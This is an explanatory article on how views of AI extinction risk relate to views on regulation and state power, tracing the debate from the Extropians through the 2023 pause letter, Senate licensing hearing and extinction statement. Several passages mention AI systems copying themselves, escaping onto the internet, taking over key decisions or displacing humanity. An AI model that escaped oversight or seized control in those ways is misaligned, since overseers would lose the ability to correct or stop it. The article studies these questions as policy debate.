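# Political disagreement in the AI risk debate: views on regulation and state power compared with views on existential risk

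## Two separate questions: how dangerous AI is and who should control it

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, and what to do about it. It began among a handful of writers in the 1990s, and by 2026 it had reached American election campaigns and the floor of the US Senate. Participants disagree about how dangerous the technology is and about state power, meaning a government's ability to permit, forbid, inspect, direct or own the development of AI. The disagreement about danger concerns what machines will do, while the one about state power is far older than computers and concerns how well governments behave and how much authority they should have over industry.

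How dangerous AI is and who should control it are separate questions, though they are easily mistaken for a single dispute between frightened people who favor government and relaxed people who favor the market. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, by the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), begins by observing that concern about AI safety and calls for government control are highly correlated, "but they should not be". Simple arithmetic shows that the two views don't logically have to go together. Polls and voting records are needed to find out whether they do in practice.

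### Existential risk and p(doom)

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses control of its future. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

A p(doom) estimate means little without an event and a deadline, and people often leave out one or both. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, kept by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns that definitions differ and that the time horizon is often missing. Some people mean extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained, and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, was unusually specific in September 2026, when he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according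 to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has given a p(doom) "not much higher than 10%", with no date. He also put the chance that all intelligent life dies out this century at around 1%. The two figures are compatible, because AIs that displaced humanity would still be intelligent life, but each on its own gives a very different impression of how worried he is.

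Estimates of p(doom) are also rough. Axios gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, while a table in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists it as 50%. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) similarly argues that experts rely on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence. Quotations from famous people are also weaker evidence than surveys of experts. A p(doom) can distinguish someone at 0.1% from someone at 10%, but probably not someone at 10% from someone at 15%.

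### The policy tools

Transparency rules require developers to publish or report what their models can do, how they tested them and what has gone wrong. Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause, but lets the developer decide whether to build them. Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before training or releasing a model. A pause temporarily stops some or all AI development. A ban forbids a type of system, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 proposal to outlaw superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

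Preemption is when a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Industrial policy is government support or direction of chosen industries through subsidies, ownership, procurement or trade controls. Both make it hard to place positions on a simple scale from small to big government. Preemption can leave companies with fewer rules, but it requires the use of federal power. Industrial policy expands the government's role and may speed up AI development.

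Some people who otherwise want a small state support liability for dangerous AI. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* starts with the example of a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust. A staunch libertarian can hold that the owner may do this only if they pay for the damage. By the same reasoning, anyone who risks other people's lives by building dangerous AI would have to pay too.

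### A decision rule

The following inequality is only an illustration, made up to keep the different beliefs apart. A person supports a rule when

p × r × L + H > C + q × A

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. H is the value of the ordinary harms the rule prevents, such as fraud or discrimination. On the other side, C is the value of the benefits society gives up, for instance medicines that arrive later. The chance that officials abuse their new powers is q, and A is the harm if they do. The units are arbitrary. With L at 1,000, three people might reason like this:

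| | p | r | H | C | q × A | Left side | Right side | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10% | 20% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 7 | Supports |
| Person 2 | 10% | 2% | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 15 | Opposes |
| Person 3 | 0.1% | 20% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10.2 | 7 | Supports |

Persons 1 and 2 are equally afraid of AI but disagree about the rule. Person 2 thinks it would barely work and expects five times as much harm from abuse as Person 1 does. Greater fear of AI could change Person 2's mind, but p would have to rise from 10% to above 75%. Evidence that the rule removes more than 15% of the risk would be enough even with p still at 10%.

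Persons 1 and 3 both support the policy, though their values of p differ by a factor of 100. Fear of catastrophe accounts for only 0.2 of Person 3's 10.2 points, and without H Person 3 would oppose the policy. Such coalitions exist. In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes the crowd that has given new hope to advocates of a pause as mixed, with worries about jobs, environmental effects, concentrated power and the political loyalties of technology companies.

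### When a rule adds to the danger

The value of r can be negative. Someone who thinks a rule would hand the lead to a more dangerous rival will expect it to raise the risk. If p is 10% and r is minus 5%, the first term is minus 5, and doubling p to 20% makes it minus 10. The more this person fears AI, the more they will oppose the rule. Their position is coherent, though it would look incoherent in a survey that recorded only p and the verdict.

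The rival is usually China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling safety oversight brings security through dominance in AI. Abiri thinks this belief is badly wrong and that national security requires stronger rules, so he disputes the sign of r.

The rival can also be domestic. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a fictional scene in which a regulator, created to prevent catastrophe, approves huge computing runs for defence contractors and turns down a harmless experiment meant to make AI easier to understand. The contractors have long-standing relationships with the government, which the researchers lack. The scene proves nothing about real agencies, but the mechanism is familiar. In a milder version, regulatory capture, established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors,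 which can push r towards zero without making it negative.

The value of r also depends on how widely a rule applies. *We're Not Ready* favours a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, if everyone could agree to one, but is much less certain that a partial pause would be good, even though its estimate of the danger is the same in both cases.

### What a benevolent planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner, two economists, treat part of this trade formally. They imagine a benevolent social planner who decides for all humankind whether to build transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. They split p(doom) into steps: such AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the important decisions (p₂), and its goals conflict with human flourishing from the outset (p₃) or start out well but fail to adjust when circumstances change (p₄). This gives

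p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives about 19%. A quite different set of estimates gives nearly the same result, with arrival certain, takeover at 30%, early misalignment at 30% and later failure at 50%. A ban affects p₁, while research on safe design mainly affects p₃ and p₄, so two people who both say "20%" may have good reasons to rate the same policy differently. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), which classifies the ways humanity might survive, also concludes that different ones call for different responses.

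The planner then compares W₀, human welfare without an AI takeover, with the gamble. If failure means immediate extinction, counted as zero welfare, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × W₁, where W₁ is welfare under AI that behaves well. The planner is indifferent when p equals 1 − W₀/W₁. With economic growth of 30% a year after the takeover, a 3% discount rate and a level of risk aversion the economists consider realistic, the planner should build only if the risk is below 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%, but the table of results has the correct figure.) With somewhat lower risk aversion, the planner accepts a risk of about 45%.

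Those two answers make the same assumptions about AI but different ones about how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The bolder version puts no ceiling on utility, while the cautious version does, so even enormous wealth can't make up for more than a small chance of losing everything.

Even the bolder planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction entirely (r = 100% in the terms used above). For a measure that removes only 2% of that risk, as Person 2 expects, the same formula gives roughly 4% of consumption. That is still far more than anyone spends on AI safety, so the model supports the case for research. It gives much less support to any particular law, because it has no term for the abuse of state power. The model assumes a benevolent planner, and opponents of regulation deny that governments fit that description. *AI Regulation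 is Unsafe* states that "Governments are not social welfare maximizers".

### Where the arithmetic gives out

When L is very large, it outweighs everything else. Raising it from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases Person 2's left side from 2 to 2,000, while the 15 on the other side stays the same. At that scale, with p at 10%, a rule that removes just 0.1% of the risk adds 100 points and one that increases the risk by 0.1% subtracts 100, so the result usually depends on whether r is positive or negative. How large L should be is a moral judgment that depends largely on whether people not yet born count as much as people alive now. Growiec and Prettner point out that if the future is not discounted at all, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value. Some critics refuse to base the decision on a term like that. In *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel tells policymakers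 to "avoid Pascal's mugging", the name philosophers give to arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome overrides all ordinary considerations.

A large L doesn't always favour regulation, because the abuse of state power may itself be an existential catastrophe. In the discussion under Tabarrok's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that the rules the most worried people consider sufficient have a significant chance of causing existential risk, through totalitarianism or through governments that handle AI safety worse than companies would. If A is as large as L, a 1% chance of abuse is enough to produce Person 2's 10 points, and raising L raises both sides. Another commenter preferred extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state, which makes A larger than L. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, replied that advanced AI also increases the risk of totalitarianism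 and that he supports a pause partly for that reason, so on his view the danger of tyranny belongs on both sides of the inequality.

The remaining difficulty is that p in the inequality is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, whereas a stated p(doom) normally accounts for whatever laws the speaker expects. Someone who puts the risk at 30% if AI is never regulated, but who trusts governments to step in, may tell a journalist 10%. Their trust in government has then lowered a number that is supposed to measure only how dangerous AI is.

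### Four combinations of views

Here, an estimate of 10% or more for the probability of existential catastrophe from AI counts as high. Some people in both the high and low groups support government regulation of AI and others oppose it, although some fit these categories only roughly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a high p(doom), which Growiec and Prettner list as 70%, and he supports regulation. His minimal proposal in 2024 was to make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, and he said he would be quite happy with a pause. Barnett's p(doom) is just barely high, and he described himself as "quite averse to very strong regulatory controls on AI". He did not reject every rule, and said he was open to a one-year pause if someone could show him that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

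The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a low p(doom) but supports regulation. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, from July 2025, he put his figure at "maybe 3%", without a time frame, and called for serious regulation, liability, auditing and international treaties. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, also has a low p(doom), with a listed estimate below 0.01%, but he argued publicly against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most capable models. Opposing regulation does not by itself show that someone has a low p(doom). In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball writes, "I oppose literally almost all AI regulation", but his reasons come from classical liberalism and a conservative's distrust of grand projects, and they don't indicate his p(doom).

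Under Tabarrok's post, Barnett argued to Kokotajlo that a one-year AI pause should cut the risk of doom by more than 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7% of people die in an ordinary year and delaying AI that might have saved them could lead to that many deaths. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for anyone who cares mostly about people now alive, but thought a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett, who put the risk at little more than 10%, found it hard to see how any measure could do that, and he doubted the mechanisms people had proposed. At his estimate, a pause would have to remove about 7% of the risk to pass the test, compared with 1% for someone who put the risk at 70%. A higher probability of doom (p) therefore makes the test easier to pass, but Barnett also had doubts about the share of the risk a pause would remove (r).

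The two beliefs may also shape each other. *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* guesses that so many people in traditional AI safety give risk estimates above 90% because they lean libertarian and need AI to be uniquely dangerous before they can justify telling anyone not to build it. The guess comes from someone self-described as "not that much of a libertarian" who feels free to object to lesser harms. The paper gives no evidence for this, but the guess can be compared with what the first people to worry about AI believed about the state.

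## 1990s to 2022: the politics of the first AI risk thinkers

The first people to argue seriously about superintelligent AI were mostly libertarians, and for about a decade most of them hoped it would improve the world. At first, those who came to fear it looked to private research rather than law.

### The Extropians

Many of the first AI risk thinkers met on the Extropians mailing list. Its organizer, the philosopher Max More, wrote in a 1996 post that the list began in August 1991. The Extropians wanted to live indefinitely, become more intelligent and eventually leave the human body behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom, who all became central to the AI risk debate, posted on the list.

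More (1991) argued in *Order Without Orderers* that people who meant to remake the human condition needed to be constrained by respect for spontaneous order, meaning order that arises from many separate decisions with nobody in charge, as prices do in a market. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) hoped society would evolve away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a network of independent agents coordinated by the market. He rejected coercion even for the good of the whole, and promised to resist any state that imposed its own judgment of which self-experiments were safe. His reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that markets could replace government altogether.

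Max More looked forward to merging with intelligent machines. He favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but complained about environmentalists' "irresponsible doomsday predictions". Anyone in this circle who decided that AI might kill everybody was therefore going against its general optimism about technology.

Libertarianism was less essential to Extropianism than the Extropian Principles suggest. Their earliest version did not include spontaneous order. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, a mailing list discussion, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he didn't get "the conceptual connection of Libertarianism with futuristic technology".

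### Yudkowsky's institute and Thiel's money

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was 20, to build a superhuman AI. One early project, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was a programming language meant to help create one. Yudkowsky soon concluded that such a machine would not be benevolent unless somebody worked out how to make it so, and that problem became the institute's main concern.

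Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who co-founded PayPal and later backed Donald Trump, began donating to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) between 2004 and 2009. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute said it had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was between a third and a half of its income. He later became less important as a funder. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000 and lists it among past donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, has given almost ten times as much.

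Distrust of government probably explains only part of the early reliance on private research. Yudkowsky expected the first superintelligence to be powerful enough that its goals would decide humanity's future, so the urgent task was to learn how to give it good ones, which no legislature could do. There was also very little for a law to control, because in 2000 nobody knew which approach to AI would succeed or how much computing power it would need. An effective ban might have had to cover everyone who owned a computer. Even people who favored big government would have had little to propose, since a law could have removed almost none of the risk.

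Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared the circle's interest in markets but not Yudkowsky's fears. In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across many competing organizations, which would keep trading ideas and products. If he was right, there would be no decisive moment to prepare for, and existing markets and property rights could handle much of the change.

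### From *Superintelligence* to the governors

Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought AI risk to a much wider public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most of the book is about how to control a superintelligence, but it also discusses what governments might do. Bostrom expected them to try to take over any project on their territory that seemed close to success, and he favored international collaboration because a race would tempt developers to neglect safety.

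Elon Musk, who recommended the book on Twitter, went further and asked for regulation. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. He wanted a regulatory body to guide AI's development. Governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, and Musk thought AI would move too fast for them to wait.

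KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, said he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend and suggested that governors of both parties work on solutions together. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, told Musk he was surprised to hear a call for regulation "before we know exactly what we're dealing with".

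This looks like an early party split, but the evidence is thin. Ducey objected to acting in ignorance, which does not mean he denied the danger. Both governors pressed Musk for specifics, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*, and he replied that government should first understand the technology better. Musk also did not favor regulation in general. At the same gathering, he met privately with Louisiana's governor, who had recently signed a law that Tesla said blocked it from selling cars in the state.

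### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom made the fullest argument for greater state power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

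As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and the materials are too common to confiscate. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, and one in a million is over 7,000 people worldwide.

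The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

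Cheap bombs are one possibility. Another is a new weapon that strongly favors whichever state strikes first. A profitable activity might also do a little damage each time until the total became ruinous, or an experiment could have a flaw that nobody suspected. Bostrom mentions AI mainly when discussing rivalry, where a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

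He then considers four ways out. Halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones could buy time. Changing people's motives would do little about cheap bombs, since a few destroyers may be enough. He estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. That leaves preventive policing, to stop individuals, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Some black balls would require both, because a single country that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone else.

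Bostrom describes a form such policing might take, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. There might be only hours or days of warning before a disaster, so states would have to build the system in advance, even if they left it mostly unused.

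Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question. He says it gives a reason for surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, but he leaves open whether other considerations outweigh that reason, so he doesn't conclude that governments should adopt these measures. Readers often miss this distinction, as a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the paper, complained.

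### The danger of permanent tyranny

Surveillance that can detect one person building a bomb can also detect one person organizing a protest. Tyrannies have often ended through rebellion or pressure from abroad, and universal surveillance under a world government would remove both. Bostrom himself warns that a world government captured by a bad enough ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and he calls a surveillance system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism".

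Bostrom offers several replies. Engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone used it, though he concedes that how well such safeguards would work in practice needs further study. A careful system built in calm times might also prevent a worse one built in a panic. Finally, some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. This last reply requires comparing the probability of a black ball with the probability of lasting tyranny, and nobody has good evidence for either.

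Hanson answered an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. This weakens the claim that the world is visibly growing more vulnerable, but a black ball could arrive without any trend before it. Hanson's other criticism, which is harder to answer, was that Bostrom set out extreme scenarios that favor more government but said almost nothing about the drawbacks, on the grounds that they were well known. Hanson wanted an equally imaginative search for new ways stronger government could go wrong. He did not defend existing institutions, however, and thought the priority should be improving how governance works.

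### What the surveys found

By this time the group discussing AI risk had grown beyond a few dozen subscribers to a mailing list. Many belonged to the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky helped to start in 2009. LessWrong's members have surveyed themselves since that year, and *Survey Results* reports that 166 people answered the 2009 survey.

| Year | Responses | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democrat |
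|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 35% | 27% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 28% | 39% |
| 2022 | 186 | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25% | 32% | 29% |

The 2022 figures are the least reliable because the sample was small and, as *2022 Survey Results* acknowledges, write-in answers distorted the results. Conservatives were rare throughout, at 4% in 2009 and 2% in 2023. Libertarians were the largest group in the first survey, but liberals and socialists together already slightly outnumbered them.

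Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, leans much further left. In its 2024 survey, with 2,078 respondents, 70% placed themselves on the left or center-left and 12% in the center. Another 7% were libertarian, and fewer than 5% were on the right. People chose whether to take part in all these surveys, and some respondents had little interest in AI. The results can't show what everyone worried about AI believed, but they make it unlikely that the movement was mostly conservative.

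The AI risk movement is best described as libertarian in origin, with a membership that later became mostly left of center. Its early thinkers came from a libertarian circle and for years asked almost nothing of the state, and Peter Thiel was a major early donor. The left had its own critics of AI, including AI ethics researchers, but many of them doubted the extinction argument. The movement's membership changed politically well before its leaders began to campaign for laws.

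### Yudkowsky's exception

Yudkowsky describes his own politics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). As a child he read a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, and concluded that government is violence. He still thinks laws rest on force, but he now distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid by obeying known rules from violence that may come from anyone at any time.

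His general rule remains fairly libertarian. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would by default leave the matter to them and the company. If it can harm bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. He believes superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so only an international agreement can deal with it. A ban in one country would leave its citizens just as exposed to a data center abroad. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

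In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, in the TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His later essay applies this even to a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea, if diplomacy fails. His institute, MIRI, also changed course, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written there by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses of AI.

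*Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* suggests that libertarians need AI to be uniquely dangerous before they can justify a ban. This partly fits Yudkowsky, whose argument depends on AI being exceptional. But he was warning about superintelligence long before he asked governments to stop it, which counts against the idea that he exaggerated the danger to justify a ban. He has also become less hostile to politicians, some of whom he found "a lot more sensible" than libertarian writing had led him to expect.

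Yudkowsky's proposal requires less surveillance than Bostrom's freedom tags because the most capable AI systems need huge numbers of specialized chips. He would gather those chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, so inspectors could watch buildings instead of people. This works only while dangerous AI needs that much hardware. If someone could build it on ordinary computers, enforcing the halt would mean monitoring the people who own them, and the objection about permanent tyranny would apply to his plan too.

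## 2023: extinction warnings and the first fight over licensing

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, four months after its chatbot ChatGPT had introduced millions of people to large language models. By the end of October OpenAI's chief executive had asked the US Senate for a licensing law, and President Joe Biden had ordered the largest developers to report to the government. AI safety advocates, who want action mainly because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, had relied on private research for about twenty years. Many of them now wanted the state to act, and their critics had to decide whether they objected to the warning about catastrophe, the proposed licensing law, or both.

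### The pause letter

The first demand came in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

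The letter's proposal was far milder than the indefinite worldwide halt Yudkowsky proposed the same month. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu and MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares. Their reasons probably varied, as the dangers listed in the letter ranged from propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. The complaint that "unelected tech leaders" were making decisions about these risks could appeal even to people who had never thought about extinction.

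A signature is therefore weak evidence of a person's p(doom) or of how much regulation they wanted. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter. Gary Marcus, who signed, told a Senate hearing in May that he had done so "spiritually, not literally", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He cared more about stopping companies from releasing unreviewed systems to a hundred million people than about stopping research.

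### Altman asks for a license

At the same hearing, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a more specific request when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would impose as king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new federal agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Before release, models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and independent auditors would check compliance.

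Altman was less sure which models should need a license. He said the easiest measure was the computing power that went into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would not need a license. Altman opposed the six-month pause, although he said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in that time.

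Extinction barely came up, even when a senator quoted Altman on it. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman responded by talking about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not elaborate. The senators who supported licensing spoke mostly about elections, fraud, privacy and work, the kinds of harm counted under H in the decision rule.

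The senators' disagreement over a new AI agency did not follow party lines. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power plants and wanted an agency that could put a careless company out of business. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, also wanted an agency. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was concerned enough to wonder aloud whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. But he said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he proposed letting people sue AI companies in federal court instead. Blumenthal also had doubts, saying that one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation and that an agency without scientific expertise would be no match for the companies.

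Marcus answered Hawley that litigation can take a decade or more. Liability has a further weakness against existential risk, because nobody could sue after an extinction. It could reduce that risk only if the fear of lawsuits over smaller accidents made developers more careful.

### One sentence about extinction

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement focused solely on extinction: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

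The statement did not propose any particular law. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to "open up discussion" of dangers that people found difficult to raise. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for guardrails, new institutions and global cooperation, but gave no specifics. The statement could have been signed by a libertarian who expected every proposed rule to fail or by someone who wanted the government to take over the laboratories. In terms of the decision rule, the signatories agreed that p × L was large and left r, C and q open.

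That restraint made the coalition possible. Critics noticed that it also let executives call their own product a threat to humanity without committing to any rule that would slow them down.

### The quarrel with AI ethics

Some of the angriest replies came from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, surveillance and labor exploitation. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects several of them. Ryan Calo argued that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by "accelerating trends of wealth and income inequality", corrupting information and using up natural resources. Mark Riedl thought that talk of extinction implied the other harms were not happening or did not matter, and pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected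 an attempt to slow or distort the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation.

Bryson's complaint only makes sense coming from someone who wanted the Act. These critics doubted the extinction argument but still favored regulation, much like Person 3 in the decision rule, who supports it almost entirely because of ordinary harms.

The two camps agreed on some policies but did not become allies. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru both attacked the pause letter, although its first footnote cites a paper they wrote with colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Bender said that people focused on existential risk were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the extinction argument to an ideology rooted in eugenics. They grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, in which the E stands for Extropianism.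 Several founders of the AI risk debate did post on the Extropians' mailing list, but the argument's origins do not determine whether it is correct.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the grievances of AI safety researchers alongside those of their critics. The safety researchers felt that opponents answered them with insults instead of reasons, and feared that fixing biased algorithms alone might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to whether people will eventually build AI agents that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think so, while ethics researchers consider it negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Their values also differ: safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, whereas ethics researchers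 give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both groups want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals, so they disagreed chiefly about danger and priorities.

Sætra and Danaher hoped ordinary risk management could ease the dispute. A chemical company plans for both near-term spills and long-term threats to its business, and they saw no reason governments could not deal with discrimination and runaway AI together. In their illustrative chart, extinction is unlikely but enormous in impact, while bias is almost certain but smaller in impact. They admitted this would not persuade everyone. Some critics believe that choosing which risks to put on such a chart is already an exercise of power, and that filling it in with their opponents would concede the point.

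### Andreessen and the accelerationists

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejected both the danger and the regulation. He said in an interview that he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023). The essay describes AI as a technology that people own and control like any other, and dismisses killer robots as something out of the movies (Andreessen, 2023). In his view, a machine is "not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (Fudzilla, 2023).

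Andreessen's objection does not address the usual argument for existential risk, which does not require AI to be alive or to hate anyone. A system that pursues a goal competently may treat people as an obstacle, much as a builder floods an anthill to make a reservoir. To rebut that argument, Andreessen would need to show that AI systems won't pursue goals of their own, or that people will always be able to stop them.

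Andreessen's political argument was stronger. It draws on the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that two groups had supported bans on Sunday liquor sales: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. In AI, as SiliconANGLE (2023) explained, the Baptists are those who sincerely believe the technology will destroy the world or society, and the bootleggers are those who exploit their panic. The bootleggers Andreessen had in mind were executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He wanted large companies to build as fast as they could, but without government protection from startups or open-source rivals.

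Andreessen did see one grave danger in AI, that China would dominate it. For anyone who holds that view, an American law that slows American companies makes the danger worse.

Andreessen went further in October with the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. He wrote that any slowdown of AI "will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. In his argument about a one-year pause, Matthew Barnett also counted the people who would die waiting for better medicine, but he weighed those deaths against a risk of around 10%, while Andreessen gave that risk no weight. The libertarian tradition that produced the first AI risk thinkers had also shaped Andreessen, one of their most prominent opponents. His manifesto ends with a list of patron saints that includes David Friedman, whose book on replacing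 government with markets had been on Max More's Extropian reading list.

By then, people who wanted AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits were called accelerationists. Not all of them shared Andreessen's confidence about safety. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, said in July that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Sutton's p might therefore be high, but he disputed L, the idea that the end of human control would be a terrible loss.

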